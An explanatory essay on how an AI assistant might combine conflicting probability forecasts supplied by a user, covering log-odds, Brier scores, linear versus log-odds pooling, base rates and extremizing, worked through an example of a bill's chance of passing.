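# How an AI assistant should combine conflicting forecasts supplied by a user

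## The request, an example and the quantities involved

Forecast aggregation, which philosophers usually call opinion pooling, combines several probabilities for an event into one. Statisticians have worked on it since at least the 1960s. It is needed when experts disagree and somebody still has to act, as when a climate panel reports to a government. AI assistants encounter the problem more informally, when a user pastes a few forecasts into a chat and asks the assistant to reconcile them.

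For example, a user's business may depend on whether a bill passes by 30 June. The price on a prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, implies a 62% chance that it will. A statistical model of past legislation gives 80%, a policy analyst 35% and a newspaper columnist 90%. About 40% of comparable bills pass. The user lists these sources and writes, "give me one number."

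Averaging the four forecasts is easy and gives about 67%. It is harder to know what that number should mean and whether the four sources are forecasting the same thing. The assistant should address both questions before choosing a formula, and it needs a few basic quantities to do so.

### Probability, odds and scores

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1−p). A probability of 80% corresponds to odds of 4, or "four to one". The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. They are also symmetric around 50%, so 80% corresponds to log-odds of 1.39 and 20% to −1.39.

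| Source | Probability | Odds | Log-odds | Brier score if the bill passes | Brier score if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 62% | 1.63 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Statistical model | 80% | 4.00 | 1.39 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Policy analyst | 35% | 0.54 | −0.62 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Columnist | 90% | 9.00 | 2.20 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Base rate | 40% | 0.67 | −0.41 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

Log-odds are useful because independent pieces of evidence add on that scale. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the event will happen divided by its probability if the event won't. Suppose a committee chair endorses the bill, and chairs are three times as likely to endorse a bill that will pass as one that will fail. Starting from 40%, the odds rise from 0.67 to 2, which is a probability of 67%. A second, equally strong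 piece of evidence, independent of the endorsement given whether the bill passes, raises the odds to 6 and the probability to 86%. Each piece adds 1.10 to the log-odds, though the first adds 27 percentage points and the second only 19. The contrast is much larger near the ends of the scale, where going from 90% to 99% takes 2.40 of log-odds, compared with 0.36 for going from 50% to 59%.

The 40% in this calculation is the base rate, the frequency with which comparable events happen, and it serves as the starting probability before the sources are considered. It also affects how bold a forecast looks. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, give the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast, although it is closer to 50%, because it is further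 from the base rate. The same reasoning makes the policy analyst look less pessimistic. The analyst's 35% is only 0.21 below the base rate in log-odds, whereas the columnist's 90% is 2.60 above it and is the boldest forecast on the list.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is calibrated, the events given 70% happen 70% of the time. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so nobody can judge it from a single one. Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. Someone who gives every bill a 40% chance of passing is calibrated if 40% of bills pass, but these forecasts don't show which bills are more likely to pass.

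The Brier score, a broader measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The columnist scores 0.01 if the bill passes and 0.81 if it fails. Someone who always gives the 40% base rate averages 0.24 over many such bills, and a useful source has to do better than that. Forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they believe, which matters for training.

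### What "one number" could mean

The user could be asking for at least three different things. One is a summary of the sources' forecasts. Another is the assistant's own best probability that the bill passes, using the four forecasts as evidence. A third is the result of a formula the user already has in mind, such as the median.

These numbers can be quite different. 67% is a fair summary even if the assistant has good reason to think that all four sources are too optimistic. But it would then be a bad answer to a request for the best probability, because the assistant should adjust the number for what it knows about the sources. If the user asked for the median, the answer is 71%, whatever the assistant thinks of the columnist.

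*On the accuracy of group credences* (Pettigrew, 2016) describes a case where averaging people's opinions gives a very different result from combining their knowledge. Two historians work in separate archives. Each archive may hold a document, and the two documents together would prove a controversial theory. Each historian finds the document in their own archive but thinks it very unlikely that the other has found theirs, so both give the theory a low probability. Any average of their probabilities is therefore low too. Yet between them they know that both documents exist, and anyone who combined their knowledge would be close to certain of the theory.

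Pettigrew suggests getting from one quantity to the other by letting the members of the group learn each other's opinions and update, and then summarising the updated opinions. An assistant with a pasted list cannot do this because it has no way to show the analyst and the columnist each other's forecasts. It has to estimate what they would conclude if they compared notes, usually without knowing what evidence each of them has.

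The purpose of the number therefore affects how the forecasts should be combined, as well as how the result should be described. Pettigrew's argument for averaging probabilities concerns only summaries of opinion. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, ask whether the result should represent the individuals fairly or track the truth. Fairness may call for equal weights, while tracking the truth calls for giving more weight to the more competent. They conclude that averaging probabilities can be justified as fair but not as a way of reflecting the evidence. A user with money at stake on the bill has no reason to give the columnist equal weight for the sake of fairness.

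In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) likewise hold that no single strategy works for every occasion, and they give an example in which two purposes require opposite results. Two people each assign a high probability to both a claim and its negation, which is incoherent because the two probabilities should sum to 100%. A faithful summary of their views should also be incoherent, but probabilities meant to guide a decision must be coherent because the standard theories of decision require it.

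The wording of a request often shows which number the user wants. A user who asks "How would you sum these up?" wants a summary, one who asks "So how likely is it, really?" wants a best probability, and one who says "average these for me" wants an average. When the wording is vague, the user's purpose may be clearer. Someone deciding whether to sign a lease before the vote needs the best probability, because the value of the lease depends on whether the bill passes. Someone drafting a paragraph on the state of opinion needs the summary. Someone filling in the last row of a spreadsheet of averages needs another average, even if a better method exists, because the last row has to be comparable with the earlier ones. Without any context, the best probability is probably the safest reading of "give me one number", since most people who ask about a bill want to know whether it will pass.

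A clarifying question takes up a turn and some of the user's patience. It is worth asking when different readings of the request give clearly different numbers and the user would act differently on them. Suppose the assistant's best probability is 55% and the average of the sources is 67%. A user who will sign a lease at anything above 50% would sign on either number, so the question is unnecessary. It matters if the user will sign only above 60%. A rough test is to multiply the chance of misreading the request by the cost of the resulting mistake. A one-in-five chance of a $10,000 error comes to $2,000, which easily justifies one short question. If the user is just curious about the news, the assistant should pick the likelier reading, mention which one it picked, and answer.

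### A source's probability as evidence

If the user wants a best probability, the assistant needs some account of what the sources' numbers are. The account that most of the Bayesian literature has adopted goes back to two early papers in *Management Science*. Robert Winkler's *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions*, from 1968, considers a decision maker who knows little about a quantity, consults several experts and must form a single distribution from theirs. Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, then set out a fully Bayesian theory of the problem. For the expert, a probability expresses what the expert knows. But "to the decision maker, the probability assessment is information", as Morris put it in a line that Lichtendahl and colleagues quote. The decision maker should treat "the analyst gave 35%" like any other observation, and ask how probable that observation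 would be if the bill were going to pass and if it were going to fail:

odds after the report = odds before the report × P(report, if the bill passes) / P(report, if the bill fails)

Suppose the user has records of the analyst's forecasts for 100 comparable bills, of which 40 passed and 60 failed. The analyst gave about 35% to 4 of the bills that passed and 12 of those that failed. A forecast of about 35% is therefore half as common among bills that pass (10%) as among bills that fail (20%). On this record, a listener who hears 35% should lower the odds of passing from 0.67 to 0.33, and so the probability from 40% to 25%. Counting directly gives the same answer, since 4 of the 16 bills that received this forecast passed.

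If the analyst had been calibrated, 35% of such bills would have passed, and the listener could have used the analyst's number unchanged. Lichtendahl and colleagues describe it as a basic condition on any Bayesian method that a decision maker whose only expert is calibrated adopts that expert's forecast. *Calibration and the Expert Problem* suggests, however, that calibration cannot usefully be defined independently of the decision maker. For example, a listener who already knows everything the analyst knows should not change their forecast after hearing the analyst's report, however good the analyst's record.

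On this view, sources that disagree are several observations, some of which raise the assistant's estimate and some of which lower it. The view also applies to sources that have motives. Valsecchi (2008), in *Learning from Experts*, points out that the Bayesian approach usually assumes that experts report honestly, while a separate literature in game theory studies experts who gain from misleading their audience. In the classic model of that kind, by Crawford and Sobel, an expert whose interests differ from the listener's never reveals everything. Suppose the columnist is campaigning for the bill and would write "90%" whether or not it had much chance. The report is then equally probable either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the columnist's number should not change the assistant's estimate. However, it is difficult to know that the columnist is doing this.

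That difficulty is general. In *Expert Judgement*, French contrasts treating expert judgments as data with the simpler practice of taking them as probabilities and averaging them. Treating them as data is hard because experts are overconfident, and their judgments are correlated with one another and with the decision maker's own through shared training and experience. The decision maker has to account for all of this in the probability of the reports, which is hard to specify. Simple averages remain in use largely because they require much less information. A user's list almost never comes with 100 past forecasts per source, so the assistant should aim for the answer the evidence view defines, but can rarely do the full calculation.

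### Whether the sources forecast the same event

All of this assumes that the four sources are forecasting the same event, which is far from certain when a user has gathered them from the web. French (2012), in *Expert Judgment, Meta-analysis, and Participatory Risk Analysis*, distinguishes two cases. In one, experts advise a particular decision maker. In the other, which he calls the textbook problem, someone gathers judgments that experts made for other purposes or for none in particular. The user is a decision maker but faces the textbook problem, because neither the columnist nor the analyst was answering the user's question.

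Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, expects such mismatches to be normal unless someone has asked every source the same questions. One climate scientist might publish a probability that sea levels will rise by at least 60 cm by 2100, and another might publish separate probabilities for 60–80 cm, 80–100 cm and more than 100 cm. The second scientist's three figures can be added to give a number comparable with the first's, so this mismatch is harmless. Similarly, if an analyst gives a 45% chance that the bill will still be in committee on 30 June and a 20% chance that it will be out of committee but not passed, the analyst's implied probability of passage is 35%.

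The forecasters may also mean different things by *pass*: passing one chamber, passing both, or becoming law. Suppose the columnist means that the bill has a 90% chance in the lower house. If a bill that passes the lower house has a 40% chance in the upper, the columnist's view implies a 36% chance of passing both, which is almost exactly the analyst's number.

Prediction markets publish their definitions, which makes the problem easy to observe there. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) found that, for the 2024 US presidential election, the platform Polymarket settled its contract on who the media called as the winner, while Kalshi settled on who was inaugurated. Their prices diverged even though both markets were very liquid, with about $3.3 billion traded on Polymarket and more than $1 billion on Kalshi. The paper attributes such gaps partly to the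 differing rules, and partly to separate populations of traders and limits on trading between platforms.

The gap can grow much larger. *When confirmation isn't departure* (speculamarkets, 2026) follows two contracts on the change of chair at the US Federal Reserve in May 2026. On 12 May their prices were less than 8 percentage points apart. Kalshi's contract, on whether the US would confirm a new chair by 15 May, resolved yes. The other, with a deadline of 16 May, had traded at 89% but resolved no because the outgoing chair, Jerome Powell, stayed on for a short handover. Averaging the two prices would have combined forecasts of two different events, only one of which happened. Even contracts with identical wording can be settled differently. According to Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026), Polymarket ruled that Cardi B's dancing onstage at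 the Super Bowl was a "performance", while Kalshi declined to decide and in effect gave refunds.

Differing deadlines are perhaps the easiest mismatch to miss. Suppose it is 1 May, and the statistical model's 80% is for passage by 31 December, while the analyst's 35% is for passage by 30 June. A bill that passes by June has also passed by December, so the later deadline must have at least as high a probability, and one person could consistently hold both views. If the bill has the same chance of passing in each month that it remains pending, a 35% chance over two months works out at about 19% a month, because 0.81 × 0.81 is roughly 0.65, the chance that the bill does not pass. An 80% chance over eight months works out at about 18% a month, which gives a 33% chance of passage by 30 June, only two points below the analyst's forecast. If the assistant had averaged the raw figures, it would have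 reported 57.5%, which is not a forecast for either deadline.

Assuming a constant monthly chance is crude, because legislatures often rush bills through before a recess. If someone can rerun the model for the right date, that is better than any conversion. But even a rough conversion is better than treating the two numbers as conflicting forecasts.

The assistant should also check whether a forecast is conditional. If the analyst's 35% applies only if a disputed tax clause stays in the bill, the assistant needs the analyst's forecast without the clause and the probability that the clause will be removed. If those are 70% and 50%, the analyst's overall forecast is about 53%.

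Finally, forecasts go out of date. *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)*, by Steinhardt and Jagadeesan, collects sources on a US interest-rate decision due on 1 February 2023. A *Forbes* writer on 2 January expected a quarter-point rise but saw a reasonable chance of a half-point one. By 18 January, futures prices implied a 94.3% probability of a quarter-point rise, and an economist at Citigroup had just dropped an earlier forecast of a half-point rise. Sixteen days of news probably explain some of the difference between the *Forbes* piece and the others. A forecast that something will happen by a deadline can also go out of date without any news. With the constant monthly chance assumed above, an analyst who gives 35% on 1 May and hasn't changed their mind should give about 19% on 1 June if the bill has not moved. When a list lacks dates or definitions and the assistant can ask only one clarifying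 question, asking for them is often better than asking what kind of number the user wants.

In the bill example, all four forecasts pass these checks. They concern final passage by 30 June, have no conditions attached and were made in the same week, so their disagreement is real.

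## Averaging probabilities or averaging log-odds

The 67% average of the four forecasts is an example of linear pooling, the statisticians' term for a weighted average of probabilities. Here the weights are equal.

Log-odds pooling averages the log-odds and converts the result back to a probability. For the bill, the average log-odds are 0.86, which corresponds to 70%. Multiplying the four odds and taking the fourth root gives the same answer, so many authors call this rule the geometric mean of the odds. For sources with probabilities p₁ to pₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ that sum to 1, the two formulas are:

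linear pooling: p = w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ

log-odds pooling: log-odds of p = w₁ × log-odds of p₁ + … + wₙ × log-odds of pₙ

The median, 71%, lies halfway between the two middle forecasts, the market's 62% and the model's 80%.

Few decisions about the bill would depend on the choice between 67%, 70% and 71%. When all the forecasts lie between 10% and 90%, the two averages typically differ by three points or less. The choice of method matters more near 0% or 100%. If one source gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 10%, linear pooling gives 5.5% and log-odds pooling gives about 3.2%. Insurance against a $1 million loss from that event would be worth $55,000 at the first probability and $32,000 at the second.

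### When each rule gives the right answer

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out the conditions under which each formula gives the exact posterior, the probability that follows by Bayes' rule when the process that produced the reports is fully known. For reports of 0.3 and 0.8, linear pooling gives 0.55 and log-odds pooling gives 0.57. Multiplying the odds, which suits independent evidence and a base rate of 50%, gives 0.63. Any of the three can be correct, depending on how the two reports were produced.

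Linear pooling is exact when the sources describe alternative cases, only one of which holds. In an example from Tammet and colleagues, a question mentions "Cambridge" without specifying whether it is the English or the American city. The claim has a 30% chance of being true of one and an 80% chance of being true of the other. If the two readings are equally likely, the overall probability is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80%, or 55%. This is the law of total probability, which weights each case by its probability. The same would apply if nobody yet knew whether the bill needed a simple majority or two-thirds, and each forecaster had assumed one or the other.

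*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, extends the argument to experts. Suppose one expert is calibrated and has taken all the available information into account, and the others have nothing to add. If the listener has no idea which expert that is, even after seeing the forecasts, averaging the probabilities gives exactly the right probability. This condition is hard to meet because a forecast can hint at how well informed its source is. For example, a columnist who gives 90% to almost every bill is less likely to be the well-informed expert, and the listener can often guess this from the forecast.

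Averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds are both exact when the sources correctly interpret the same evidence. If two analysts read the same committee report and both correctly conclude that a bill has a 70% chance of passing, either method gives 70%. This case is a reason not to multiply the odds, but it doesn't favour one average over the other.

The two methods do give different results in some cases of overconfidence. Suppose two sources have independent evidence, the base rate is 50%, and each source reports twice the log-odds that its evidence supports. The first source's evidence supports odds of 4 to 1, but it reports 16 to 1, or 94%. The second's supports 2 to 1, but it reports 4 to 1, or 80%. Independent evidence adds on the log-odds scale, so the correct combined odds are 8 to 1, or 89%. Averaging the log-odds halves each reported value and adds the results, which gives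 exactly this answer, whereas linear pooling gives 87%. This works only because there are two sources. With four, each would have to report four times the log-odds its evidence supports for the equal-weight average to be exact, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

Philosophers have a further argument for geometric averaging, which applies when people share their whole set of opinions. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg discuss two people with the same starting opinions about a coin. One sees the first toss land heads, and the other sees the second land tails. If each reports a probability for all four possible sequences, taking geometric means and rescaling them to sum to 100% correctly gives heads-then-tails a probability of 100%. Linear pooling gives it one third. But the geometric method works here because each person reports 0% for the sequences they have ruled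 out. If both had reported only their probability for heads-then-tails, each would have said one third, and either rule would have returned one third. A user's list is like this second case because it contains only one number per source.

Pettigrew and Weisberg also consider people who report how likely they think each possible bias of the coin is. If one has seen 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other 30 heads in a different 100, the geometric pool of their opinions is what a single person would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100. It is correctly centred at 50% but reflects only half the data. Linear pooling leaves two peaks, near 70% and 30%. For a single event, however, the better result from geometric pooling can favour averaging probabilities over averaging log-odds. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that, with equal samples and a common family of starting opinions, pooling the opinions about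 bias geometrically gives a probability for the next toss that equals the arithmetic mean of the two people's probabilities.

For example, suppose two testers start with no view about how often a system fails. One sees 12 failures in 20 trials and the other sees 18 in a different 20. They put the probability that the next trial fails at 59% and 86%. Averaging the probabilities gives 73%, averaging the log-odds gives 75%, and someone who had seen all 40 trials would say 74%.

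None of these conditions describes the four forecasts of the bill very well, so it is useful to know how much accuracy is lost by using the wrong rule. Tammet and colleagues simulated 100,000 forecasts from two sources in each of several settings and measured the loss in bits, where losing one bit is equivalent to halving a bettor's wealth. Using log-odds pooling where linear pooling was exact lost 0.002 bits per forecast, and the opposite mistake lost 0.015. Over 100 forecasts, the bettor would end up with about 13% less money in the first case and 65% less in the second. When the sources had independent evidence and neither average was right, the losses were larger, at 0.070 bits for log-odds pooling and 0.089 for linear pooling. Choosing the wrong average may therefore do less harm than averaging when neither average is right.

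Each rule also has a guarantee that requires no assumptions about the sources. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) shows that the best average to use depends on how forecasts are scored. Suppose two experts say 10% and 50%, and a listener who can't judge between them picks one at random. The expected Brier score is 0.53 if the event happens and 0.13 if it does not. Answering 30%, the linear pool, lowers both by 0.04, and no other answer guarantees a larger improvement. Under the logarithmic score, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, log-odds pooling has the best guarantee and gives 25%. If the event happens, forecasts of 0.01% and 1% get very different logarithmic scores but nearly the same Brier score. Someone who cares about the difference between such forecasts has a reason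 to prefer log-odds pooling.

### Several outcomes and new evidence

Log-odds pooling can give inconsistent answers when a user asks about several outcomes. Suppose a bill will pass by June, pass later or never pass. Three forecasters each give 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. Log-odds pooling, applied to each outcome separately, gives each one 32.5%. These add up to 97.5%, although one of the three must happen. Linear pooling gives a third to each. The median does worse than either method, with 25% for each outcome and a total of 75%.

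The three figures can be rescaled to sum to 100%, but the probability of one outcome then depends on how finely the user has divided up the others. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives an example in which one expert gives three outcomes 60%, 36% and 4%, and another gives them 75%, 5% and 20%. Taking geometric means and rescaling gives the first outcome 75%. If the user had asked only whether that outcome would happen, log-odds pooling of the same experts' 60% and 75% would have given 68%.

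Linear pooling avoids this problem, and it is essentially the only rule that does. As Dietrich and List explain, mathematicians proved around 1980 that when there are more than two possible outcomes, only linear pooling meets two requirements. First, an event's combined probability must depend only on the probabilities the sources give that event. Second, if all the sources give the same probabilities, the combined probabilities must match them.

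A different weakness of linear pooling is that its result depends on whether the forecasts are averaged before or after they are updated on news. Suppose the assistant has only the analyst's 35% and the columnist's 90%, and a committee chair then endorses the bill, which everyone agrees should triple the odds of passing. If the assistant averages first, it gets 62.5%, which rises to 83% after the update. If the two forecasters update first, they reach 62% and 96%, and the average is 79%. Log-odds pooling gives 87% in either order, because tripling every source's odds also triples their geometric mean.

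Dietrich and List call this property external Bayesianity. They point out that without it, someone could influence the result by choosing when to disclose information. They consider it a reasonable requirement when the sources share information and differ only in how they interpret it, but not when each has private information.

Defenders of linear pooling can reply that the news should also change how much the listener trusts each source. The columnist, who thought the bill likely to pass, had more reason to expect an endorsement than the analyst did. Suppose chairs endorse 60% of the bills that will pass and 20% of those that won't. The columnist's forecast then implied a 56% chance of an endorsement, and the analyst's implied 34%. If the listener initially trusted them equally, the weights should now be 62% for the columnist and 38% for the analyst. Averaging the updated forecasts with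 these weights gives 83%, the same result as averaging the original forecasts and then updating. So linear pooling is consistent if the assistant revises the weights, though it then has to keep track of them.

### One source near 0% or 100%

Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so one very confident source can outweigh all the others. The table shows how the combined forecast for the bill changes as the columnist becomes more certain and the other three forecasts stay the same.

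| Columnist's forecast | Linear pooling | Log-odds pooling | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67% | 70% | 71% |
| 99% | 69% | 81% | 71% |
| 99.9% | 69% | 89% | 71% |
| 99.99% | 69% | 93% | 71% |
| 100% | 69% | 100% | 71% |

If the columnist's forecast rises from 99% to 99.99%, a change of about one percentage point, the forecast pooled by averaging log-odds rises by 12 points. If one source gives 0% and another gives 100%, the log-odds average is undefined.

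This sensitivity can change a decision. Tammet and colleagues prove that the linear and log-odds pools always fall on the same side of 50% when there are two sources. With three sources, they can fall on opposite sides. For example, forecasts of 99%, 25% and 25% have a mean just under 50%, but log-odds pooling gives 69%.

The median is the same in every row of the table because it depends only on the middle forecasts. This protects it against a typing error or an exaggeration, but it also means that the assistant would ignore a columnist who had good reason to be certain.

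### The dispute over a default

The two sides disagree mainly about whether a rule should respond so strongly to extreme forecasts. Sevilla (2021), in *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, recommends log-odds pooling as the default. He argues that it has done better in large empirical comparisons, makes a group update like a single Bayesian, and handles extreme forecasts well. Suppose one source gives an event 10% and another gives it 0.1%. If the second source lowers its forecast to 0.01%, the log-odds pool falls from 1.0% to 0.3%, while the linear pool stays at about 5%. A listener who trusts the second source should presumably care about that tenfold change.

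*Average probabilities, not log odds* disputes the assumption that extreme forecasts rest on stronger evidence. Suppose two experts forecast the exact sequence of the next 20 tosses of a coin. One gives every sequence the same chance, about one in a million. The other gives a particular sequence 10%, which is a less extreme number but claims remarkable knowledge. Log-odds pooling gives that sequence 0.03%, and linear pooling gives it 5%. As with the forecasts of rain in Phoenix, a forecast's boldness depends on how far it is from the base rate, and log-odds pooling ignores that distance. The post adds that unreliable sources can do only limited damage to an average of probabilities, and that decisions depend on probabilities rather than log-odds.

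One reply offers a counterexample. Nine people say that a lottery ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain. Log-odds pooling gives about one in 20 million. But another reader describes a case with the same numbers in which the mean is the better estimate. Ten people estimate the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine work from the length of the sequence and give tiny probabilities. The tenth has looked it up, found that it occurs in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. No formula that uses only the ten numbers can get both cases right.

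Another reply describes a simulation that favours log-odds pooling. All the experts follow the same stream of news, but each stops at a random time, and nobody knows who stopped last. Later forecasts tend to be more extreme because less uncertainty remains, so it helps to give extreme forecasts more influence. Log-odds pooling beat linear pooling across a wide range of settings, and its advantage was larger when the news was more volatile. The original poster accepted that the model was good. It is also a fairly natural description of people following a bill through a legislature. But the simulation's creator thought that such models were weak evidence and that the question was empirical.

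Sevilla also allows exceptions. He recommends averaging probabilities when the forecasts come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions. When the list contains badly calibrated outliers, he would exclude them if possible and otherwise use a method such as the median. The two sides therefore agree about the clear cases but differ on what to do when the user has provided little more than a list of numbers.

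### Comparisons on real questions

The best-known comparison is *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), which used forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions from a forecasting tournament. Log-odds pooling had a better Brier score than the mean or the median, and an extremized version, derived from a statistical model of how experts arrive at their forecasts, did better still. As *Aggregating forecasts* notes, the model's assumptions turned out to be wrong for the tournament data, so the extremized version's success there is an empirical finding and doesn't confirm the model.

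The other large comparison Sevilla relies on is Simon M's analysis of 847 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The typical question had 78 forecasters. Log-odds pooling again came first, followed by the median and then the mean, whether or not recent forecasts received more weight. The table compares these results with those in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026), which combined language models' forecasts on 94 questions.

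| Brier score (lower is better) | Mean | Median | Log-odds pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, equal weights | 0.138 | 0.134 | 0.130 |
| Metaculus, recent forecasts weighted more | 0.122 | 0.121 | 0.116 |
| Douven, ten cloud-hosted models | 0.312 | 0.343 | 0.360 |
| Douven, five smaller local models | 0.340 | 0.354 | 0.378 |

The order is reversed for the language models. Douven asked them about questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. All the questions were resolved after the models' training data ended, and the models could not search the web. Under these conditions they forecast so poorly that always answering 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25, would have beaten every combined forecast in the last two rows. When forecasters are this overconfident, a rule that stays closer to 50% will usually score better, and linear pooling usually stays closer.

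The same effect, in the opposite direction, may explain part of the advantage of log-odds pooling among humans. Metaculus forecasters were clearly underconfident until about 2020, which favours any rule that gives more extreme probabilities. When both averages were extremized, each by its best amount, they had the same Brier score on Metaculus questions, and log-odds pooling did better only on the logarithmic score. On about 200 later questions, log-odds pooling and the median performed almost identically.

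A larger study of language models, *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), found little difference between averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds. It formed 1,121 pairs of models using forecasts from ForecastBench, a benchmark of real-world questions, and compared each pair's combined forecast with the single best model in its group, which was never part of the pair. Averaging probabilities equalled or beat the best model for 6.2% of pairs, and averaging log-odds did so for 4.6%. But averaging log-odds came within 5% of the best model's Brier score slightly more often, for 33% of pairs against 31%. Learning the weights from past forecasts made a much larger difference than choosing between the two equal-weight averages.

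Most of the human evidence comes from crowds of dozens or hundreds of people answering the same question on the same platform, whereas a user typically has a handful of very different sources. A 1978 experiment by David Seaver, closer in size to the user's case, used 11 groups of four people and 100 general-knowledge questions. The two averages performed about equally well. Sevilla suspects this is because few of the forecasts were extreme.

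### A default and its exceptions

Equal-weight log-odds pooling is a reasonable default for combining human, market or statistical forecasts about one event, and it gives the bill a 70% chance. The case for it is modest. It did somewhat better in the two large human comparisons, and it lets the assistant account for later news without recalculating from scratch. If all the forecasts lie between 10% and 90%, the assistant shouldn't spend the user's time on the choice of method.

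Before pooling a forecast below about 2% or above about 98%, the assistant should try to find out what it is based on, so that it can decide whether to keep it. A columnist's 99.9% is probably a figure of speech, but a 0.1% from someone who has just seen the sponsor withdraw the bill should settle the question. If the assistant can't find out the basis and there are at least three sources, the median is safer.

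Linear pooling is better when the forecasts rest on rival assumptions, such as different readings of the voting rules. Each forecast's weight is then the probability of its assumption. Linear pooling is also better when the user wants probabilities for several outcomes that must sum to 100%. If the forecasts all come from overconfident language models, it is probably safer, although the evidence for this is thin.

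The hardest case is a rare event with high stakes, such as the 1% and 10% forecasts of a $1 million loss. The two averages of those forecasts differ by a factor of 1.7, and neither the theory nor the data clearly supports one over the other. The assistant would do better to give both figures and try to find out why one forecast is ten times the other.

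## When to move the combined forecast away from the average

Linear pooling and log-odds pooling both average the forecasts, so the result always falls between the lowest and the highest. If two sources each give a bill a 25% chance of passing, both methods return 25%. But the correct probability could be 10% or 50%, depending on how often similar bills pass and whether the two sources have different evidence.

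Suppose two sources with independent evidence each start from the pass rate of comparable bills and arrive at a 25% chance that a bill will pass, or odds of 1 to 3. If half of comparable bills pass, each source started from even odds, so its evidence divided the odds by 3. Together, the two pieces of evidence divide the odds by 9, which leaves odds of 1 to 9, or 10%. If only 10% of comparable bills pass, each source started from odds of 1 to 9, so its evidence multiplied the odds by 3. Together, the two pieces multiply the odds by 9, which makes them even, or 50%.

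### Adding up departures from the base rate

The general rule for independent evidence is easiest to write in log-odds:

combined log-odds = base rate's log-odds + the sum, over all sources, of (source's log-odds − base rate's log-odds)

Each bracket measures how far one source's evidence moved its forecast from the base rate. Lichtendahl and colleagues explain that every forecast already includes the base rate, but the combined forecast should count it only once. The rule assumes that the sources are calibrated, started from the same base rate, and have evidence that is independent given whether the event happens.

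When the base rate is 50%, its log-odds are zero and the rule just multiplies the sources' odds. For the four forecasts of the bill, this gives odds of about 32 to 1, or 97%. With the actual base rate of 40%, the rule gives 99%. Neither figure is a sensible answer, because four people or models following the same bill will share much of their evidence.

The base rate can determine whether the average should move up or down. Eric Neyman, a computer scientist who works on forecast aggregation, was deciding whether to travel to Mazatlán, Mexico, for a solar eclipse. An American weather model gave a 70% chance of cloud and a Canadian one gave 20%. The base rate for cloud there at that time of year is about 25%. The 20% forecast is only just below the base rate, so it is weak evidence for a clear sky and multiplies the odds of cloud by 0.75. The 70% forecast multiplies them by 7. Log-odds pooling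 averages the two forecasts to 43%. If the evidence behind them were independent, the correct answer would be higher, at 64%. Multiplying the two odds and ignoring the base rate would instead lower the forecast to 37%.

Full independence is implausible here too. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* explains that numerical weather models work from observations by balloons, radar, satellites, aircraft and volunteers, and that two models will use many of the same observations. The thesis also gives a medical example of the danger of assuming independence. A disease affects 0.1% of people, and a test is ten times as likely to come up positive for someone who has it as for someone who doesn't. One positive result raises the probability of disease to about 1%. A second positive from an equally good, independent test would raise it to about 9%, but if the second test has exactly the same false positives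 as the first, the probability stays at about 1%.

### Between shared and independent evidence

Neyman has another example, in which the forecasts agree. Someone picks a coin whose chance of landing heads could equally well be anything from 0% to 100%. Two forecasters each see one toss land heads, and both correctly put the chance of heads on the next toss at two-thirds. If they saw the same toss, the combined forecast should stay at two-thirds. If they saw different tosses, the coin has landed heads twice, and the combined forecast should be three-quarters.

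Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, describe a similar case with a different answer. Someone draws a coin at random from a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see it land heads once, and each gives a two-thirds chance that it is the two-headed coin. If they saw the same toss, the combined forecast should also be two-thirds. If they saw different tosses, it should be four-fifths.

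Multiplying the odds gives four-fifths, which is correct for the basket but too high for Neyman's example. In the basket, the forecasters are predicting which coin was drawn, and once that is known, the tosses are independent. In Neyman's example, they are in effect predicting the next toss. Knowing how that toss lands doesn't settle the coin's bias, so the two earlier tosses remain related. The multiplication rule therefore requires slightly more than separate observations.

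An assistant that receives "two-thirds" twice can't tell which of these situations it is in. It needs an assumption about the overlap, and most real cases lie somewhere between complete overlap and none. Suppose each source's departure from the base rate has two parts, one from evidence that all the sources share and one from evidence that only it has. Then, on the log-odds scale:

correct answer = base rate + shared part + sum of the private parts

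average of the sources = base rate + shared part + average of the private parts

An average of four sources gives the private evidence only a quarter of the weight it should have. Extremizing compensates by moving the combined forecast further out. The usual method multiplies the average log-odds by a factor greater than 1:

combined log-odds = factor × average log-odds
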